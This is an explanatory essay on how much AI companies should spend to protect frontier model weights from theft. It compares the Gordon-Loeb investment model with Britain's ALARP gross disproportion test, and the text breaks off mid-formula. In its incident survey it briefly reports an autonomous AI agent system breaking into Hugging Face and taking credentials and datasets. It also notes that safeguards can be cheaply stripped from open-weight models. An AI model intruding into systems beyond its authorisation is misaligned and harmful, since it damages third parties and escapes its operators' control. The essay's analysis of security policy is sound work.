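# How much to spend against catastrophic theft: the Gordon-Loeb model and ALARP's gross disproportion test

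## The question: how much protection against theft is enough?

Security economics studies how people and firms decide what to spend on protection against attack. Its best-known result, from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002, is that a firm should spend much less than the loss it expects. British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to adopt a protective measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it averts, so a firm may have to pay more for a measure than the measure saves. The two rules may lead to similar budgets for many ordinary risks. They lead to different budgets when the possible loss is enormous and falls mostly on people who have no say in the spending, as with the theft of a frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time.

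### What a thief takes

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. RAND, an American research organisation, defined them in a 2024 study of weight security as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, but the resulting weights are stored as a file. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the AI policy researcher Brundage estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take up a few terabytes, about what a portable hard drive holds. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the owner's involvement.

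Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers, which lets them watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. When Anthropic found in 2026 that some customers had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported them. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees. A company can't monitor or ban someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines.

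The best available evidence on what happens to weights outside their maker's control comes from "open-weight" models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models with the House select committee on China, found that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that tracing the results is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. It also reported that anyone can strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee was arguing against American dependence on Chinese technology and had reason to stress the dangers, but these points don't depend on who made the model. They also apply to stolen weights, which the owner can't recall any more than published ones. A thief may prefer to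 keep the copy private, though, in which case fewer copies would circulate but the owner would have even less idea where they were.

Some things limit the damage. Running a large model takes specialised chips, which not every thief has. A stolen model also loses its edge as rivals catch up. The committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. If equivalent weights will be free to download within half a year, only the extra harm the thief can do before then should be attributed to the theft. Brundage replies to such arguments that some weights will always be worth guarding closely, either because they cost billions to train or because they perform very sensitive tasks.

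The robbed firm may bear rather little of the harm from a theft. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for a model that is not yet on sale and performs unusually well for its price. If he is right, the owner would lose few customers to the thief. The serious damage would come from what the thief does with the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on the defences of AI companies, suggests this could include faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics, which would mostly harm people outside the firm. Economists call this kind of cost an externality; here it is called "outside harm".

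The firm may also bear less than its share of the harm because, as Brundage points out, the public might never learn about a hack. Users and national security would then suffer the damage, with no direct harm to the company's finances or reputation. A breach that does become public, though, could ruin the company's reputation.

### Who could do it, and what has happened so far

Most writers on the subject agree that a capable state could steal a leading company's weights if it tried hard enough. RAND's study, as summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and estimates which are feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nations. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should resist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly the third level,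 enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not intelligence services. That is one author's judgement from published information, and no inspector has confirmed it, but Brundage reached a similar view a year earlier and noted that the companies acknowledge the gap.

The term "state attacker" covers intelligence services and groups with comparable resources. Brundage cites the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and reportedly cost about a billion dollars, to show what a determined government will pay. One European intelligence agency estimates that around 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. Only some of them can have anything to do with AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported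 that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said that autumn that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities" for AI companies. He also counted Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as countries with significant technical ability in AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

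But the Reuters journalist Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases are known in which attackers stole model weights. She was reporting on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt. Related incidents had become public by November 2026, but none is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights.

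Several cases involve insiders. A former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and passing them to China, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. In October federal authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer stressed that the charge concerned a recording statute, not trade secrets or work for a foreign government, and Clayton, who cited the case, did not call it state-sponsored. OpenAI already trained its staff to expect approaches from spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and then starts asking about work.

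Other incidents were intrusions or lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of a cluster of lapses at Anthropic that spring. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights. In July an autonomous system of AI agents, later traced to OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

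The incident closest to weight theft happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two separate breaches, the earlier of which the company's investigators attributed to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks later disclosed that "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" were also affected for a limited set of accounts (quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). These were customers' unfinished models, far behind frontier models.

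Much of what politicians call AI theft is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Chinese officials have rejected such accusations before. The Washington Times (2025) quotes an embassy spokesman who called a House committee's claims about DeepSeek "groundless". Distillation doesn't copy the original weights. Just Security, a legal and policy publication, calls it a well-established and often legitimate technique, and notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability any one campaign transfers. The more a rival can get through distillation, the less a developer would protect by spending on weight security,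 even if that security were perfect.

So the record doesn't support an estimate of how often states try to steal weights or how often they succeed. The list of known cases would be short if few states had tried, but also if several had succeeded without the owner noticing or saying so. Insurers can price burglary from claims data, but no similar data exists for weight theft, so any figure for the chance of a successful theft is a judgement.

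### Expected loss and the cost of the next measure

Gordon and Loeb break a risk into three quantities. The threat, *t*, is the chance that an attack takes place. The vulnerability, *v*, is the chance that an attack succeeds if it takes place. The loss, λ, is the damage a successful attack does. They write *L* for *t* × λ, and the expected loss, before the firm buys any new protection, is

*v* × *L* = *v* × *t* × λ.

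Suppose a company holds customer records. The chance of an attack over the coming year is 50%, an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and a breach would cost $2 million. Then *L* is $1 million and the expected loss is $100,000. In any one year the company loses either nothing or $2 million, and $100,000 is the average over many such years or many such companies. Averaging is a natural way to think about stolen customer records, but much less natural for an event that might happen once.

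The company now considers several measures, with invented prices, in the order it would buy them. Each measure lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and each percentage point it removes cuts the expected loss by $10,000.

| Measure | Cost | Chance of success afterwards | Expected loss averted | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | $10,000 | 4% | $60,000 | $10,000 |
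| Monitoring service | $20,000 | 3% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Outside audit | $12,000 | 2.5% | $5,000 | $42,000 |

The whole programme costs $42,000 and averts $75,000, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the login keys. The monitoring service costs twice what it saves, and the audit costs 2.4 times what it saves. A measure can therefore pass when the programme is tested as a whole but fail when tested separately. The order of purchase also matters, because the audit would avert more if the company bought it first.

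Three rules compete to say where the company should stop:

- The net-benefit rule, which the Gordon-Loeb model applies to security, tells a firm to spend until the last dollar of protection averts one dollar of expected loss.
- The gross disproportion test, which British law uses to decide whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it averts.
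- Protection by attacker, the approach behind RAND's security levels, has a firm decide which attacker it must be able to resist and then buy whatever resisting that attacker takes.

Under the net-benefit rule, the company buys the login keys and stops. Under the gross disproportion test, the answer depends on what counts as "gross". If a measure is required unless it costs more than three times what it saves, the company must buy all three measures, which together cost 42% of the expected loss. That is above the Gordon-Loeb ceiling. Under that ceiling, the best total budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, for a wide range of assumptions about how spending reduces vulnerability. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the ceiling applies to the total budget and the gross disproportion test applies to the next measure. Protection by attacker uses neither at this stage.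 Cost comes in earlier, if at all, when the company picks the attacker to defend against.

Security also has downsides beyond the money spent on it. Brundage argues that the biggest downside at AI companies is slower research, for example when fewer employees can work directly with the weights.

### The theft used as an example

To compare the rules, suppose an AI company holds the weights of a frontier model. A state attacker is certain to try to steal them, so *t* = 1. Under the company's present protection, the attempt has a 20% chance of success. A successful theft costs the company $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion. The 20% probability and the cost of any protection both cover the whole period during which the model is worth stealing.

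The total loss λ is then $100 billion. With *t* equal to 1, *L* is also $100 billion, and the expected loss is $20 billion. The company's share is $2 billion and the outside harm is $18 billion. Each percentage point that a measure cuts from the 20% reduces the expected loss by $1 billion, of which the company would bear $100 million.

All of these numbers are assumptions. Setting the threat to 1 simplifies the arithmetic and fits what officials say about espionage, though nobody has shown that any particular state has made the attempt. The 20% vulnerability could easily be too low, because real companies like this one may not be able to stop a state at all. The $10 billion loss is a little over 1% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. The loss would be smaller if the theft stayed secret and larger if it cost the company its lead.

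The $90 billion is the least certain figure. If a government used stolen weights only to help its own companies catch up, the damage would be commercial and strategic, and people in different countries would estimate its size differently. If the weights reached someone who wanted to build a pathogen, the damage would have no obvious upper limit. According to Alper, Khanna warned in letters that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

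People disagree about whether to put a money value on such harm. Deaths and lost military advantage have no market price, and people can mistake a number picked for convenience for a measurement once it is in a formula. Supporters argue that the company has to choose a budget anyway, and that spending $500 million when it could have spent $5 billion already implies a judgment about how much the harm matters. They add that stating a figure at least lets critics correct it.

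A single figure also doesn't show the spread of possible outcomes. A 20% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.2% chance of losing $10 trillion both give an expected loss of $20 billion, so the formula treats them the same.

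## The case for spending less than the expected loss

If a company expects to lose $200,000 to a breach, a security programme that costs more than $200,000 loses money even if it works perfectly. Gordon and Loeb (2002) built a model on this limit in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* and found that the best budget is usually far below it, because each further dollar of protection tends to reduce the expected loss by less than the one before.

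### The model

Gordon and Loeb consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The firm already has some protection and decides, once, how much to add. They assume that the firm can lower the vulnerability *v* but not the threat *t*, though they concede that a firm can reduce the threat from its own staff by restricting their access. As before, *L* is *t* × λ, and the expected loss is *v* × *L*.

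They write *z* for the extra spending and *S*(*z*, *v*) for the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent it. *S* is the "breach function", and it describes how quickly money turns into safety. They make three assumptions about it:

- **A1:** *S*(*z*, 0) = 0. Information that no attack can reach stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- **A2:** *S*(0, *v*) = *v*. If the firm spends nothing more, its vulnerability stays where it is.
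- **A3:** *S* falls as *z* rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the last. With enough money the firm can bring *S* as close to zero as it likes, though never all the way.

The argument depends mostly on A3. Under A3, *S*_z, the change in *S* per extra dollar, is always negative but shrinks towards zero as spending rises. This rules out fixed costs, since even the first dollar has to reduce *S*. Gordon and Loeb defend the assumption by pointing out that most firms already have firewalls and an IT officer, who can always give security a little more time.

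The benefit of spending *z* is the fall in the expected loss, [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L*. Subtracting the cost gives

net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

One more dollar of protection costs a dollar and cuts the expected loss by −*S*_z × *L*. The firm should keep spending while that saving exceeds a dollar. Because the saving shrinks as spending grows, there is a single stopping point, where

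−*S*_z × *L* = 1.

If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should add nothing.

The best budget is below *v* × *L*. The firm could spend nothing and get a net benefit of zero, so the net benefit at the optimum can't be negative. Spending is therefore at most [*v* − *S*] × *L*, which is less than *v* × *L* because *S* never quite reaches zero. This result barely depends on the shape of the breach function, unlike the 37% figure, which depends on it heavily.

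The other important assumption is that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result of a gamble. Gordon and Loeb compare two investments. One is equally likely to gain $200,000 or lose $100,000, and the other is equally likely to gain $40,000 or $60,000. A risk-neutral firm is indifferent between them because both average $50,000.

### A worked case

To get actual budgets out of the model, Gordon and Loeb try two families of breach function. The first is

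*S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β,

where α and β (at least 1) measure how productive security spending is. The optimal budget is

*z* = [(*v* × β × α × *L*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α,

or zero if that comes out negative.

In their example α is 0.00001, β is 1 and *L* is $400,000. With those values the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance that an attack succeeds, $200,000 cuts it to a third, and $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. Suppose the chance starts at 50%, so that the expected loss is $200,000. Then *v* × α × *L* is 2, its square root is 1.41421, and the optimal budget is 0.41421 / 0.00001, or $41,421. That is 20.7% of the expected loss. (One circulating copy of the article prints *v* as 0.52, but the authors' figures only fit 0.5.)

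Here is what happens to the same firm at other budgets:

| Extra spending | Chance an attack succeeds | Expected loss remaining | Saving from the last dollar | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $2.00 | $0 |
| $20,000 | 41.7% | $166,667 | $1.39 | $13,333 |
| $41,421 | 35.4% | $141,421 | $1.00 | $17,157 |
| $73,576 (37% of expected loss) | 28.8% | $115,223 | $0.66 | $11,201 |
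| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $200,000 | 16.7% | $66,667 | $0.22 | −$66,667 |

A firm that spends $100,000 exactly breaks even, but its last dollar saves only 50 cents, and it would be $17,157 better off spending $41,421. At that lower budget, more than a third of attacks still succeed. A firm that follows the model accepts this because reducing the chance of a successful attack any further would cost more than it saves.

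The firm in this example spends nothing extra on information whose vulnerability is already 25% or lower, since the first dollar would save less than a dollar. Above that point its budget rises with vulnerability, though more and more slowly. With β equal to 1, the optimal budget in this family never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. The maximum rises to about 30% when β is 2, and approaches 1/e, about 36.8%, as β grows. (The number *e*, roughly 2.718, appears whenever something shrinks at a steady percentage rate.)

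### Why a very vulnerable asset may merit no spending

The second family is

*S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1),

with an optimal budget of

*z* = ln(1 / (−α × *v* × *L* × ln *v*)) / (α × ln *v*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the same α, *L* and *v* as before, this gives $47,123, or 23.6% of the expected loss.

The two families give similar answers at a vulnerability of 50%, but the answers diverge as vulnerability rises. In the second family, spending works much better on information that is already fairly safe. The first $100,000 removes nine-tenths of a 10% chance that an attack succeeds, but only a tenth of a 90% chance. In the 90% case the expected loss is $360,000, but the first dollar of protection saves only about 38 cents and later dollars save less, so the best budget is zero. Gordon and Loeb calculate that, for these values of α and *L*, spending is worthwhile only when vulnerability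 lies between roughly 10% and 70%.

Gordon and Loeb illustrate the upper end of vulnerability with a company trying to sell a business unit. So many people inside and outside the company know about the sale that watching them all would be expensive and still wouldn't keep it secret. They conclude that managers should look at how much the next dollar reduces the expected loss, however large that loss is.

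This result doesn't always hold. Gordon and Loeb use the second family to show that A1 to A3 don't guarantee that budgets rise with vulnerability. Lelarge (2012) showed in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that budgets do rise if a dollar always cuts the breach probability of a more vulnerable asset by at least as many percentage points as that of a less vulnerable one. Only the first family meets this condition.

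A budget can also fall as vulnerability rises for the opposite reason, because the weaker asset is cheap to fix. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model for managers by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, follows an invented appliance maker that spends in steps of $1 million. The company has two databases worth $100 million each, one with a 20% chance of a breach and the other with an 80% chance. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou assume that spending reduces the risk faster on the weaker database. Their formulas give $4 million to the safer one, which has an expected loss of $20 million, and $3 million to the weaker one, which has an expected loss of $80 million. The $3 million cuts the weaker database's chance of a breach to less than 2%.

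A company protecting model weights would have to know which case it is in. If a state attacker would almost certainly get through today, there could be cheap gaps left to close, or it might be that nothing affordable would help. Under the model, spending is justified in the first case but not in the second, and the vulnerability figure alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Where the 37 percent ceiling comes from

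Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling separately for each of their two families of breach functions. They left open whether it holds for every breach function that satisfies A1 to A3. It doesn't, but in 2012 two mathematicians showed that it holds for a much wider class than those two families.

The class depends on the proportional fall in risk per dollar, which I'll write as *h*:

*h* = −*S*_z / *S*.

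If the next $1,000 cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 49%, it removes 2% of the remaining risk, so *h* is 2% per $1,000. A breach function is "log-convex" if *h* never rises as spending grows, meaning each dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the one before.

Let *z* be the optimal budget and *h* the proportional fall at that point. Every earlier dollar cut the remaining risk at least that fast. Compounding over *z* dollars gives

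*S* ≤ *v* × e^(−*zh*).

At the optimum −*S*_z × *L* = 1. Since −*S*_z equals *h* × *S*, this is the same as *h* × *S* × *L* = 1. Multiplying both sides by *z* and then using the bound on *S* gives

*z* = *zh* × *S* × *L* ≤ *zh* × e^(−*zh*) × *v* × *L*,

and dividing by the expected loss gives

*z* / (*v* × *L*) ≤ *zh* × e^(−*zh*).

The right-hand side now depends only on *zh*. It is close to zero when *zh* is very small or very large and peaks at *zh* = 1, where it equals 1/e. So the optimal budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. In the worked case *zh* is 0.293, which puts the bound at 21.9%, just above the actual 20.7%.

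A firm spends little when protection works very badly, because it isn't worth buying, and when it works very well, because a small amount removes most of the risk. Budgets are largest, relative to the expected loss, somewhere in between. A firm at the ceiling spends 37% of its original expected loss, still expects to lose another 37%, and saves the remaining 26%.

Lelarge proved the ceiling for any breach function that is log-convex and never rises with spending, even if the function has kinks where it has no derivative. According to Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov independently showed in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012) that log-convexity is enough.

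Lelarge also gave a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. Suppose a firm can choose from a menu of protections, each of which lets through some fraction of attacks, and suppose they work independently, so that an attack has to get past each in turn. The chance of success is then the original chance multiplied by all those fractions. A sensible firm buys first whatever removes the largest share of the risk per dollar, so the share removed per dollar falls as the budget grows. (Strictly, this requires that the firm can buy part of a protection.)

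That argument is weaker when protections depend on one another. If a company encrypts its weights but leaves the keys on the same server, it gains little until it moves the keys. Moving them then removes a larger share of the remaining risk than encryption did, so *h* rises. Diminishing returns in the sense of A3 don't rule this out. If three equal payments cut the chance that a theft succeeds from 50% to 30%, then 15%, then 5%, each removes fewer percentage points than the last but a larger share of the remaining risk (40%, then 50%, then 67%). *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that the ceiling can fail for functions like this, and cites papers by Willemson and Hausken.

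Gordon and Loeb mention two other qualifications. If the new protection has a fixed cost, the firm has to add it to the budget, which can take spending above 37% of the expected loss, and if the fixed cost is large enough the firm should buy nothing. If no amount of money can remove part of the vulnerability, the ceiling applies only to the part that money can remove, so the best budget is a smaller share of the total expected loss.

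The ceiling is a share of the expected loss, which is easy to confuse with the potential loss. Gordon and Loeb think the expected loss is typically about a tenth of the potential loss, and they warn that security vendors naturally prefer to talk about the potential loss. The company with customer records in the earlier example could lose $2 million but expects to lose $100,000, so the ceiling on its budget is about $37,000.

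### Attacks in clusters and attackers who respond

The original model has one decision and at most one loss. Real attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone publishes a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) changes the model so that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. The modelled firm can adjust its rate of spending at any moment as attacks arrive. Its security loses value at 20% a year, and sudden large purchases cost extra.

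In a numerical solution of the model, a firm faces about 60 attacks in a year, with an initial vulnerability of 65% and an average loss of $10,000 per breach. Without new spending, it expects to lose about $395,000. The best policy raises spending when attacks cluster and lowers it as the cluster passes, which cuts the expected loss to about $142,000.

A firm that starts with almost no security does up to 15% better this way than it would with the best constant rate of spending, while a firm that starts out well protected gains under 3%. The improvement over a firm that knows the average number of attacks but ignores the bursts is only 0.04% to 0.6%. A firm that also underestimates the number of attacks, planning for 27 instead of about 61, loses much more, between 7.6% and 11.4%. So in this model, knowing how often attacks come matters far more than knowing that they cluster.

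The authors also report that more clustering calls for more spending, but for comparison they weaken the clustering by making each burst fade faster, which also reduces the number of attacks. By their formula, the firm faces about 61 attacks a year in the clustered scenario and about 33 in the other. When they hold the average number of attacks constant, spending differs only slightly.

Callegaro and colleagues explain that the gains from tracking clusters are small because the firm in their model is still risk-neutral, so only the average size of a loss affects its policy, not the chance of an exceptionally large one. They cite the original model's 37% ceiling but don't prove a version of it for their own. They also had to assume their numbers, because public data on how often a single organisation is attacked is poor. Their model suits a firm that suffers many small breaches, which doesn't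 describe the theft of model weights, where one success is enough.

An attacker who reacts to the defence changes the budget much more. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the threat is a fixed number. Ebel and Mitra keep the breach function and the risk-neutral firm but add an attacker who can try any number of times, pays for each attempt, and stops when another isn't worth the cost. The firm knows this and sets its budget first. Ebel and Mitra find that the firm should generally spend substantially more than in Gordon and Loeb's model.

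The reason is that enough protection can make the attacker give up altogether. In one of their illustrations, a breach costs the firm 10 units and gains the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and an attempt has a 75% chance of success before the firm spends anything. If the attacker could try only once, the firm's expected loss would be 7.5 and its optimal budget about 1.7, or 23% of that loss. But the attacker can try again, so an unprotected firm expects to lose about 9.3. Working through their formulas gives an optimal budget of about 6.9, which brings the chance of success per attempt below 10%, and at that point the attacker doesn't try at all. That budget is about 74% of the expected loss, twice the supposed ceiling. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the chance of a breach now falls to exactly zero at a certain level of spending, and a function that does this isn't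 log-convex.

Deterrence costs more when the attacker values the target more. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls below roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from success. An attacker who pays $1 million per attempt for something worth $1 billion would keep trying until that chance fell to about 0.1%. A state that wanted a frontier model might be in that position, and a company might then find that deterrence isn't worth the cost. The model also assumes that the attacker weighs costs against gains as a business would, which an intelligence service may not do.

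### The same rule in law and policy

Versions of the net-benefit rule are common outside security economics. In American negligence law the best known is the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* in 1947. A barge had broken away from its moorings in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the injury, *L*. An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. (Hand's *L* is the whole injury, closer to λ in the Gordon-Loeb notation.)

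Hand's formula counts injuries to other people, while λ in the original Gordon-Loeb model is the firm's own loss. Gordon and Loeb later extended the model to count harm to others. A court that applied the Hand formula to a theft of weights would consider what the theft did to its victims.

Read literally, the formula also compares the whole cost of a precaution with the whole expected injury, which is right only if the precaution removes the risk completely. *How Much Is Enough?*, a piece on data security by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, has the same problem. It recommends adding security as long as the next measure costs no more than the probability of a breach times the cost of the breach. After the firm in the table has spent $41,421, its remaining expected loss is $141,421, so a further $50,000 measure would pass this test. But under the example's breach function, that measure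 would cut the expected loss by only about $37,000. Economists who use the Hand formula usually avoid the problem by comparing the cost of a precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm, which is Gordon and Loeb's condition.

American regulators have applied a similar test to companies that hold consumers' data. The Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers repeatedly stole its guests' payment details. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case proceed and described the legal standard as a cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the probability and size of the harm to consumers at a given level of security against the cost to consumers of stronger security. This is one meaning of "reasonable security". Under this standard, a company can suffer a breach without having broken the law.

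In counter-terrorism, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have made the most sustained case for the rule. Because nobody knows the probability of a terrorist attack, they asked in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) how many attacks a security budget would have to prevent to pay for itself. They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the September 2001 attacks. They calculated that, to be justified, this extra spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. They argued that fear of terrorism had led officials to skip the comparison of costs and benefits that other safety regulators make routinely.

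The method would also suit weight theft, where the probability is equally unknown, but its answer depends on the size of the attack. The spending would have to prevent far fewer attacks to be justified if each were as destructive as those of 2001. An opponent of Mueller and Stewart would say that the money is meant to prevent attacks of that size.

Businesses also use the Gordon-Loeb model itself. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of his university's business school, that the Better Business Bureau had recommended it to small firms deciding what to spend on cybersecurity. Active Cyber (2026), a security blog, describes it as a widely applied benchmark.

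### The losses Gordon and Loeb left out

The model was made for cases such as small firms with customer records. Gordon and Loeb assume that λ, the loss from a breach, is finite and smaller than "some very large number", which they call *M*. They write that the model "is not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic.

Gordon and Loeb give the reason in two footnotes. They think it is no longer realistic to assume that a firm is risk-neutral when the potential loss is above *M*, because people who face a catastrophic loss would rather pay its expected value for certain than take the gamble. A risk-averse firm should spend more than the optimum in the model, by an amount that depends on how averse it is, but the article doesn't calculate that amount. Gordon and Loeb also agree with an earlier group of computer scientists who had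 recommended that early attempts to measure security stick to systems with modest requirements.

Later in the article they add that estimating the loss is a problem when the loss is huge, which they expect for many national and public assets. They also say that the model leaves out harm to outsiders and how attackers change their strategy when a firm spends more. All three problems apply to the theft of a frontier model.

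The model excludes catastrophic losses because a decision-maker may not be risk-neutral about them. The proof of the spending ceiling holds for a loss *L* of any size, so anyone can put $100 billion into the formula and get a budget. That budget is meaningful only if it makes sense to be risk-neutral about a $100 billion loss.

Gordon and Loeb never say how large *M* is, so a company could argue in good faith that its loss from a theft falls below *M*, since its weights are private property and not a national asset. In the example theft the company's own loss is $10 billion, which would be serious but not catastrophic for a company as valuable as OpenAI. The company's λ excludes the catastrophic part of the loss, which falls on other people.

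## The case for spending more than the harm averted

Learned Hand's formula excused an owner from taking a precaution that cost more than the expected injury. Two years after he set it out, the English Court of Appeal applied a stricter test, excusing the owner only if the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk. British safety regulators still work from that decision.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

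Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery, a coal mine in Wales. He was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. It gave way at a fossilised tree, which was slippery and hadn't bonded with the clay around it.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. According to the summary in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure. So the Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines, had to show why it hadn't done more, whereas in an American negligence case like Hand's, the injured side normally has to show that the owner should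 have done more.

The Board argued that the sides of the roadway were strong and that nothing had pointed to a hidden defect. It also said that if it had to line this roadway, it would have to line every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The court rejected this because the Board only had to support the roadways that needed support, and the Board had never worked out which ones those were or compared the cost of supporting them with the risk.

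Lord Justice Asquith wrote that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. Only a "gross disproportion" between the two excuses the owner, with the risk being "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must make this comparison before any accident. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner should give to cost.

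Asquith's wording is stricter than the numbers regulators later attached to it. If a measure costs three times the harm it averts, the risk is a third of the sacrifice, which few people would call insignificant. The judges named no ratio, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, notes that the courts have still given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross.

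The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE holds that this phrase and ALARP call for the same test, so a judgment about a mine roadway now applies to most British workplaces.

### Three regions of risk

*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE's division for major industrial hazards wrote for inspectors, first classes a risk by its size as unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, or broadly acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the owner must reduce it or stop the activity, and no cost-benefit analysis can justify carrying on. If it is tolerable, the activity may continue as long as the owner takes every measure that passes the gross disproportion test. If it is broadly acceptable, inspectors will usually not press for more, although the owner must still take any further step that is reasonably practicable.

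Radiation limits illustrate roughly where the tolerable region begins and ends. Regulators assume that each millisievert (mSv) of radiation raises a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer by 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the economist Fingleton (2025) led for the British government. British law caps the dose that nuclear sites and other users of radiation may give a member of the public at 1 mSv a year. HSE considers a risk of death of one in a million a year broadly acceptable, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) translates into a dose of 0.02 mSv. So for public exposure, the tolerable region runs from a risk of about 1 in 20,000 down to 1 in a million for each year of exposure.

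The upper boundary is less absolute in practice than in theory. The legal dose limits are fixed, but ONR also sets upper thresholds that are not legal limits. If a plant exceeds one of those, ONR will consider shutting it down, but may let it keep running if the operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk quickly.

The Gordon-Loeb model has no equivalent of the unacceptable region. In the model, a firm's optimal spending can be zero for an asset that is very vulnerable and expensive to protect, and the firm then continues to bear the risk. Under the British framework, if the risk is in the unacceptable region and nothing affordable would reduce it, the firm has to give up the activity.

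### The disproportion factor

In the tolerable region, the test comes down to a ratio. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* tells inspectors that a measure is not worth doing if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor,

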